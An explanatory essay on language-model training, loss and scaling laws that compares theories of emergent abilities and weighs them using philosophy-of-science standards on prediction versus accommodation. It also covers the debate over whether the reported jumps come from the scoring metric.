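# How language models acquire capabilities: telling predictive theories from after-the-fact accounts of emergence

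## Next-token training, loss and emergence

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train the model, developers run it over text that people have written and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. The procedure contains no instruction to learn arithmetic or programming, yet models that start out this way can add numbers, write working software and find security flaws. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether anyone could have predicted which abilities would appear. Predictability matters in practice because, according to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the ability to find and exploit critical software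 flaws would be harder to handle if it appeared suddenly at some model size than if it developed predictably.

### Tokens and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens produced by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Their corpus of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

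Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the training procedure. The parameters start at random values. The model reads a sequence and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, using only what came before. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next and turns it into a penalty. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. The average penalty is the loss, or cross-entropy:

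loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token based on the tokens before it. A lower loss is better.

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model, having read the first five words, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25. (Treat the name as one token.) With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. With natural logarithms it is 1.39 nats, which is the same quantity in another unit. Perplexity reverses the logarithm, giving 2² = 4 or e^1.39 = 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. If it gives the following token a probability of 0.5, the penalty there is 1 bit, the average over the two is 1.5 bits and the perplexity is about 2.8. Confident mistakes bring large penalties. If the model gives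 the right token a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 6.6 bits. Log-perplexity, a term common in recent work, is another name for the loss.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Longer tokens are harder to predict, so equally good models with different tokenizers get different average losses per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte of text avoids this problem, but the result still depends heavily on the text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had a loss of 0.667 bits per byte on general web pages and about half that, 0.337, on code from GitHub.

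### What a scaling law forecasts

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions) and found that, with ample data, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a fitted constant, and the exponent, 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, if the formula held that far. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape mattered much less than its size. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

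Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with both parameters N and training tokens D in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

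Putting real models into the formula shows what it is good for. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher the parameter term comes to about 0.05 and the data term to about 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99 nats. Nearly all the avoidable loss sits in the data term. Chinchilla used the same computing budget for a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms come to 0.08 and 0.16, and the total to 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out from their smaller runs that a model of this kind would do better, then trained it, and it did. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, the routine that updates the parameters, and in smaller tests that change alone improved results.)

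These formulas are fitted to data and can mislead. For a tenfold increase in computing, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling both equally, by a little over three times each, and attributed much of the disagreement to the training schedule and the small models in the earlier work. Other groups have since replicated the equal-scaling result, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between regimes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power-law shape as unresolved.

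Even a perfect scaling law would forecast only an average over all tokens. Answers to arithmetic problems, or the decisive line in a working exploit, make up a tiny share of those tokens, and the formula has no separate term for them. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It scored higher on conceptual physics (67.2% against Gopher's 49.4%) but lower on college mathematics (32.0% against 37.0%) and econometrics (38.6% against 43.0%). Some of this variation is probably noise, because the individual subject tests are short. Still, nobody could have told from a predicted loss reduction of 0.06 nats which scores would rise and which would fall.

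### Pretraining, post-training and elicitation

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model predicts the next token over a vast corpus. Post-training then shapes the model for use. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards the model's successful attempts. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that these later methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that pretraining supplies.

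With that essay, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 pretrained models since GPT-3.5, all measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models became far more useful during the first period, even though loss was falling slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The data are limited support for so strong a conclusion, because the held-out set is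 small and OpenAI changed tokenizers along the way, possibly without correcting for it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capability measures began rising faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer per question. One index showed no acceleration. It was based on a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

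A capability is a task that a model can do to a stated standard under stated conditions. Elicitation is any method of bringing a capability out, such as better prompts, access to tools or a little further training. Asking a model to work step by step can improve its mathematics a good deal without changing its parameters. A failed test may therefore reflect the tester's method, so CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, checks whether researchers disclose conditions such as reasoning effort, tool use and prompting strategy. It also warns that a paper can disclose all of these and still understate what a model can do because the prompt was poor.

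The method used to elicit an ability can greatly change the model size at which it seems to appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three-digit addition and subtraction as appearing in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, when the model saw only a few worked examples in its prompt. It also lists eight-digit addition, a harder task, at 40 million parameters, in models fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps. Those models are over 300 times smaller. This kind of fine-tuning teaches as well as elicits, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but any claim about the size at which language models learn to add has to specify the prompting or fine-tuning used.

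### Senses of emergence

Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" its usual meaning in this field: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They describe performance on such an ability as staying near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rising well above chance. For instance, with one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on a test of reading words in context, while Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing.

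The definition does not require the change to be sudden or hard to foresee, although, as the CSET explainer observes, readers generally take both to be part of the claim. The threshold also depends on what counts as having the ability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 13 billion, but a user who wanted correct sums would put it much nearer 175 billion. Wei and colleagues also warned that the threshold is not fixed, since better data can lower it. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. Researchers have disputed ever since whether the jumps are real or come from the scoring.

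Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, distinguish three claims that researchers make using the word "emergence". The first is that performance improves sharply as models or training data grow, as in the addition scores. The second is that models have abilities nobody specifically trained them for. Published examples include numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. The third is that internal "world models" form during next-token training. Their example is a small network that was trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board.

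Any one of these claims can be true without the others. The Othello work involved no increase in scale. An ability that nobody trained for might grow gradually, and a sharp jump might occur on a task that is very common in the training data. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence incomplete in all three cases, partly because outsiders seldom know what a model's training text contained and so cannot rule out memorised answers.

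They propose a stricter definition, under which emergence requires the network to have reorganised itself so that a few higher-level internal variables are enough to predict its behaviour, without reference to individual parameters. A jump in scores does not establish this. A computer program missing its final control loop fails every test and passes once a programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call that change emergent. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same standard and report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued under the 2022 definition have not been tested against it.

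The strict standard for emergence suits someone who wants to know what has happened inside a network. The plain sense is more useful for anticipating abilities. Under it, an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones, however fast the change came and whatever caused it.

### The competing explanations

The compression view holds that a model with limited parameters must find the regularities that produced varied text in order to predict it, and that its abilities come from using those regularities. The world-model view holds that good prediction leads a network to represent the things the text describes, such as the position of pieces on a board. The circuit view attributes an ability to a set of components that come to carry out a computation together. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*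 (2024) adds that some circuits are possible only in models with enough layers. The skill-unit view holds that a model picks up many separate pieces of knowledge, each either learned or not, whose small contributions add up to a smooth loss curve. The last view attributes the sudden jumps to scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Several of these views could be true together, and a sympathetic reader can fit almost any of them to an ability that has already appeared. The word-in-context test shows why such a fit may be worth little. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training on next-token prediction, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. This explanation was reasonable given what was known at the time, but PaLM then passed the test with the same one-directional design at a larger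 scale. In November 2026, when OpenAI's loss figures came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, this counts against all five views as forecasting tools. Each should be judged by what its proponents predicted and whether it came true.

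## What makes a prediction count as evidence

An explanation can agree with the facts because it is correct, or because its author adjusted it until it agreed. Philosophers of science call the second case accommodation and contrast it with prediction, in which a theory yields a result that its author did not use to build it. The difference matters when comparing explanations of emergence.

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much a successful prediction supports a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were fit only to impress "the ignorant vulgar".

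### Risky predictions and novel facts

In 1919 Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theory traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. The case did not seem to fit the theory, but Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper (1957), in *Science*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove they were daring enough, the first to commit a crime and the second to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits either act equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

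Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during an eclipse. In 1919 they did so and compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. They might have found no shift, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction. He also warned against making predictions, as soothsayers do, that are so vague they can hardly fail. "Larger models will gain surprising abilities" is one such prediction. A forecast that the score on a named test will pass 50% between two stated amounts of training compute could easily turn out wrong.

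Popper's rule is too strict if it means dropping a theory at its first failure. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, points out that physicists kept Newton's theory even though it could not properly explain the moon's motion when Newton published it. Lakatos judged whole research programmes, each made up of a core theory and the supporting assumptions that its defenders revise over time. A progressive programme leads to the discovery of facts that nobody had imagined or that rival programmes contradicted. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and observations of a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when the comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, theorists only adjust their theories to fit facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most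 industrial society and explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

Lakatos also advised patience, because a new research programme may need decades before it predicts anything. An account of emergence that has so far explained only known results may still be right, but it does not yet have the kind of support that Newton's theory gained when Halley correctly predicted the return of a comet.

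### Whether the date of the evidence matters

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and Keynes thought this reason accounted for all the extra support that prediction seems to provide. The philosopher Colin Howson supported this view with a simple example. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that 30% are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black is based on the data, and the data still support it very well.

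Known facts can also support a theory if the theorist did not rely on them. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain. Einstein's theory accounted for the drift, although he had not used it to construct the theory. For this reason, many philosophers now care more about whether a theorist used a result than about when it was discovered.

Some statisticians hold that, once the data are in, the evidence about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each one makes the data. This is the likelihood principle, and it implies that it does not matter whether anyone thought of a hypothesis beforehand. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues against it. She repeats the statistician George Barnard's objection that, whatever happens, someone can propose that things "just had to turn out the way they actually did", and no hypothesis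 will fit the data better. Mayo instead requires a hypothesis to pass a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. Some hypotheses built from the data can still meet this requirement. For example, a teacher who averages a class's exam scores and reports an average of 62 bases the claim on the scores, but if the average were not 62, the calculation would have given a different number.

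The philosopher Patrick Maher devised a thought experiment to support the view that advance prediction matters. One person watches 99 coin flips that follow no visible pattern, recites them back and predicts that the next will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same data, yet the second person's forecast for the last flip is far more believable. The chance of guessing 99 flips is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so this person almost certainly has some method that works. Another philosopher, Marc Lange, changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The two forecasts then seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. Advance prediction therefore seems to matter as a clue to something else about the theory.

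Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that whether a theory predicted its data or was fitted to them is often a clue to overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a theory with many adjustable parameters can overfit by matching the noise along with the pattern, which makes its later predictions worse. A standard correction, the Akaike score, takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose this logarithm is −50 for a model with 3 parameters and −46 for a model with 10. The second model fits better, but the first has the higher score, −53 against −56, so it should predict new data better.

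Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. An onlooker who can calculate both theories' Akaike scores, which weigh fit against the number of adjustable parameters, doesn't need to know who predicted what. But if the onlooker can't see how the scientists built their theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Successful predictions matter in the same way for most verbal explanations of emergence, because nobody can count the adjustable parameters in an explanation of why a model learned to add.

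Scientists seem to agree that it matters whether a prediction came before the data, at least when they lack full information. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) discusses a scientist who already has her data and pretends to have predicted them. People regard this as close to fabricating a result, which would be odd if fitting a theory to known data supported it just as much as predicting them.

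### A worked example

Divide the possible amounts of training compute into ten ranges, and suppose that a certain ability will first appear in one of them. A theory gives a probability of 0.6 to the fourth range and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine. A rival theory allows the ability to appear at any scale and gives each range 0.1. If the ability appears in the fourth range, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the theories by the ratio of these probabilities:

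odds afterwards = odds before × (0.6 / 0.1) = odds before × 6

A reader who thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. A reader who had given it odds of 1 to 10 should now give it a probability of about 38%. If the ability had instead appeared in one of the other nine ranges, the evidence would have favoured the rival by 2.25 to 1, because the first theory gave each of those ranges a probability of only 0.044.

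Now suppose that another author holds a general theory that does not specify the range. It comes in ten versions, each giving 0.6 to a different range and 0.4 to the rest. The author waits until the ability appears in the fourth range and then publishes the version that favours it. That version did give the result a probability of 0.6. Before the result, though, the author had no reason to prefer it to the other nine, so it deserved only a tenth of the credence in the general theory. The probability that the general theory gave to the fourth range is the average over its versions:

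(1/10) × 0.6 + (9/10) × 0.044 = 0.10

The rival also gave it 0.10, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the general theory gains no support. People who already accept the theory can still use the result to decide which version to believe. The philosopher John Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. When a theorist uses data to fix a free parameter, those data support the finished theory only if there are independent grounds for its core.

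This arithmetic doesn't depend on when the prediction was made. If the core of the theory had implied the fourth range all along, its 6 to 1 would be justified even if everyone already knew the result. But readers seldom know how many versions of a theory an author considered and dropped. A forecast dated before the result shows that the author didn't choose the version to fit it.

Mayo would ask how often each procedure goes wrong. If the rival theory is true, a range named in advance will contain the result one time in ten. Someone who waits for the result can produce a version of their theory that appears to have a 6 to 1 advantage every time. Making many forecasts and reporting only the successes has a similar effect. With twenty independent forecasts that each have a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

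Mayo also objects that such ratios compare only the theories someone has thought to include. Finding one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. Similarly, any third theory that gives the fourth range a probability of 0.6 gains as much support from the result as the first theory does. One result can therefore support several explanations of emergence, and only a result to which they give different probabilities can help distinguish them.

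### Five grades of support

The evidence for a theory of emergence falls into five grades, depending on how the researchers arrived at the match between theory and result.

| Grade | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Accommodation | Fitted the explanation to a result they already knew |
| Held-out fit | Fitted the account to some cases and checked it on others that already existed |
| Parameter-free derivation | Computed a value from separately measured quantities, adjusting nothing to match the result |
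| Predicted intervention | Stated what a change to the data, model or training would do, then tested it |
| Registered forecast | Froze and dated a prediction before the data existed |

Testing a formula on held-out cases guards against overfitting. This protection is weaker than it appears if the researchers tried many formulas on those cases and published the best one, or if they already knew roughly what the cases looked like when they chose the formula.

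A derivation with no free parameters leaves less room to fit a theory to results that are already known. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for deep linear networks, which are neural networks without the steps that let them compute curved functions. Under certain starting conditions, the equations of training split into separate equations, one for each pattern linking inputs to outputs, and theorists can solve these exactly. In the solution, the network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, which matches experiments. The main weakness is the idealised setting, since no working language model is linear.

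Researchers can also test a supposed cause by predicting what will happen if they change it, then making the change. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. The researchers then changed when this representation developed and confirmed that its development caused a later jump in grammatical ability.

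Registering a forecast prevents researchers from fitting the theory to the result, but it can tempt them to manipulate the data to match the forecast. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has one advantage, because scientists who accommodate data have less motive to manipulate them. It helps if someone other than the forecaster runs the test.

These grades describe how much freedom the researchers had, and a higher grade does not always mean stronger evidence. A precise derivation that could have failed is stronger evidence than a registered forecast that models will improve. An intervention on a small model may reveal a cause that a forecast from a fitted curve never would.

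### Lead time, false alarms and abilities that never arrive

People who want warning of a dangerous ability need to know a forecast's lead time, meaning how long before the ability appears the forecast is made, as well as whether it came true. Forecasts tend to get easier as the lead time shrinks. Biderman and colleagues found an example of this when they studied memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce passages of its training text word for word. Partly trained versions of a large model were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. But a partly trained version exists only once the expensive training run is under way, whereas forecasters can train and test a small model before that run begins.

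The false-alarm rate is the share of abilities a forecaster predicted among those that did not appear. Suppose two forecasters each consider 50 abilities, of which 10 appear by a stated scale and 40 do not. The first forecaster predicts 9 of the 10 that appear and 20 of the 40 that do not, while the second predicts 6 and 4, respectively.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities announced, of the 10 that appeared | 9 | 6 |
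| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of all announcements that came true | 31% | 60% |

An announcement from the second forecaster multiplies the odds that the ability will appear by 6, the same ratio as in the worked example, while one from the first multiplies them by only 1.8. But the first forecaster missed only one ability, and the second missed four. A developer worried about a catastrophic ability might accept many false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

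A study that looked only at the 10 abilities that appeared would rank the first forecaster higher and could not calculate the false-alarm rate. It would also give a perfect score to anyone who predicted every ability every time. Testing a forecasting method therefore requires a list of abilities that did not appear, chosen without regard to how the method performed on them. The list also needs to state the scale or date by which each ability had not appeared and how researchers tried to elicit it.

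When an event is certain to happen, researchers can test a theory by how well it predicts the timing. Induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern, form abruptly early in training, so researchers can score a forecast of when they form by how many training steps it was off.

### How AI researchers apply these standards

Much research on how language models work starts from a finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories about how an animal got its spots. A structure inside a trained network may look important but be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one category of input. Researchers once hoped to understand networks through these neurons, but later work showed that they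 harmed performance and arose early in training.

Saphra's remedy is to repeat the analysis on versions of the model saved during training. Saphra and colleagues had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped each model in its cluster, but one cluster might instead have held slower models that would eventually join the other. In the saved versions, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some models did move to the cluster that generalised better. Saphra concedes that watching training cannot settle every question, and that claims about causes require interventions.

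In *How a model got its weights*, Trott combines evidence from timing with evidence from intervention. Trott and a co-author studied how small models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training. At about the same time in one model, certain attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, began to pick out the word that indicates the meaning ("marinated"). This could have been a coincidence, so the researchers disabled the heads at each stage of training. Disabling them had no effect before the ability appeared and weakened it afterwards, but never removed it entirely. Larger models had more heads that could perform the same function.

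Biderman and colleagues judge AI research by historian of science Thomas Kuhn's criteria for a good theory: accurate predictions, consistency with itself and with other theories, breadth of scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in revealing new phenomena. They find that most of this research does not produce theories that could be judged this way. Researchers describe trained models in detail but rarely predict beforehand what a model will do. For contrast, they cite Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long. Darwin predicted that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

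Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by researchers' ability to do three increasingly difficult things: predict a property of a model from its training set-up, intervene when training is heading somewhere undesirable, and design a training procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Their best example of prediction comes from memorisation. One group stated in advance that models would be more likely to memorise text they met late in training. The first experiments found that order made no difference, but later experiments with better methods found the effect. Biderman and colleagues regard this persistence as good science, but it could also become accommodation if researchers refine their methods until they get the expected answer and then stop. How strongly the later result supports the hypothesis depends on whether the improved experiments could also have contradicted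 it.

Biderman and colleagues treat successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, because a prediction can succeed without explaining anything. Someone can forecast a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it, as happens with scaling laws for loss. Someone can also find a training recipe by searching through enough settings, with no idea why it works. An unexplained curve with a good record is still valuable for warning, but nothing in the curve indicates whether it will hold when developers change the architecture or the training method.

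Simon and colleagues think a theory that both predicts and explains is on its way, and they call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics. They want it to start from first principles, make falsifiable quantitative predictions and state where it stops applying. They argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of data, since researchers can record every parameter and every update during training. So far, theorists can accurately predict performance on new data for networks simplified so that their output depends linearly on their parameters. But these networks barely change their internal representations as they train, so theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Learning mechanics also deals mainly in coarse averages over a whole network or dataset, so even a mature version might, like a scaling law, predict loss but not particular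 abilities.

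## The view that sudden jumps come from the scoring rule

Researchers reported many of the best-known jumps in 2022. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that the scoring rules had produced these jumps. Unlike most explanations of emergence, theirs included a short derivation and a list of predictions, which they tested.

### The jumps reported in 2022

BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled to test language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Scores on most tasks rose smoothly as models grew, but on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped.

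One of the tasks combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Each prompt contained two worked examples, a method called few-shot prompting. Wei and colleagues found that scores jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a family of Google models whose smaller versions scored close to zero. Scores also jumped at around the same scale when models had to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscramble the letters of a word or answer questions in Persian.

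Two members of the team also sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 25 tasks on which performance first jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and others on which it jumped only with PaLM. They saw no clear trend in the kinds of task. Arithmetic tasks were less likely to show a jump than tasks about analogies or emotional understanding, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of jumps were in arithmetic. Wei later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which included results from other tests.

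Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played some part in the sudden jumps. They warned that requiring an exact match on a long answer could hide steady improvement.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a mathematical argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024).

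Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and mistakes at different positions are independent. An answer of k tokens is then completely right with probability p^k, and it contains k(1 − p) wrong tokens on average. For a ten-token answer:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
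| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the exact-match score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On a 100-question test, a model with p = 0.5 would score zero about nine times out of ten, and researchers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

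The argument connects directly to scaling laws. If L is the loss on the correct token in nats, then p = e^(−L). When L falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, with exponent α, the exact-match score is

accuracy = exp(−k · (N_c / N)^α)

To reach the same score, a model therefore has to be k^(1/α) times larger for a k-token answer than for a one-token answer. If α were 0.5, a ten-token answer would need a model 100 times larger. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also derives the factor k^(1/α).

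Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. The usual rule gives a model one point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between the probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

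Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The researchers expected the jumps to disappear if they scored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer), and the jumps did disappear. They also expected even the smallest models to get a few answers completely right, given enough questions. When they generated more questions, every model scored above chance. Finally, they expected each extra digit to cut accuracy by a roughly constant factor and increase edit distance by a roughly constant amount, and the scores approximately followed both patterns.

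These results are mostly held-out fits, since the models and their reported jumps already existed. The prediction about longer answers comes closer to a parameter-free derivation, because p^k follows from the score on one-digit answers with nothing to adjust. But Schaeffer and colleagues claim only a qualitative match and acknowledge that mistakes in different positions are not independent. Their prediction about small models was the riskiest, because if those models had lacked the ability altogether, extra questions would only have produced more wrong answers.

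If sudden jumps come from the scoring rule, those on BIG-bench should be concentrated under particular metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled data, over 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice rule. Schaeffer and colleagues then used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, and the jumps disappeared.

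The rescoring is good evidence about those tasks. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many tasks use the two metrics in the first place. If nearly all of them did, nearly all jumps would occur under those metrics whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some reported jumps may be flukes, given how many combinations of task, metric and model family BIG-bench contains. (They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.)

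They also set out to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, the score jumped. Another set classified handwritten characters. Its accuracy improved gradually, but the score rose abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

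This resembles a predicted intervention, although the researchers changed only the scoring rule, not the data, models or training. It shows that a scoring rule can create a jump. But the demonstration would have worked even if the jumps in language models had some other cause, so it is not a severe test of the claim about language models.

The paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities and concludes only that the ones reported so far are probably a product of the analysis. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

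### Whether smooth scores help to forecast usable abilities

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the sceptics that people want an exact match on many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smooth score would be very useful if it could predict when the exact-match score will rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

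This demand is fair, because once a curve is known, anyone can find a scale on which it looks smooth. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden jumps in capability to learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can reach grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning are similar because one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. If researchers knew every step and how often models got it right, they could multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance of completing the task. But they may not know how to break a task into steps until somebody has solved it.

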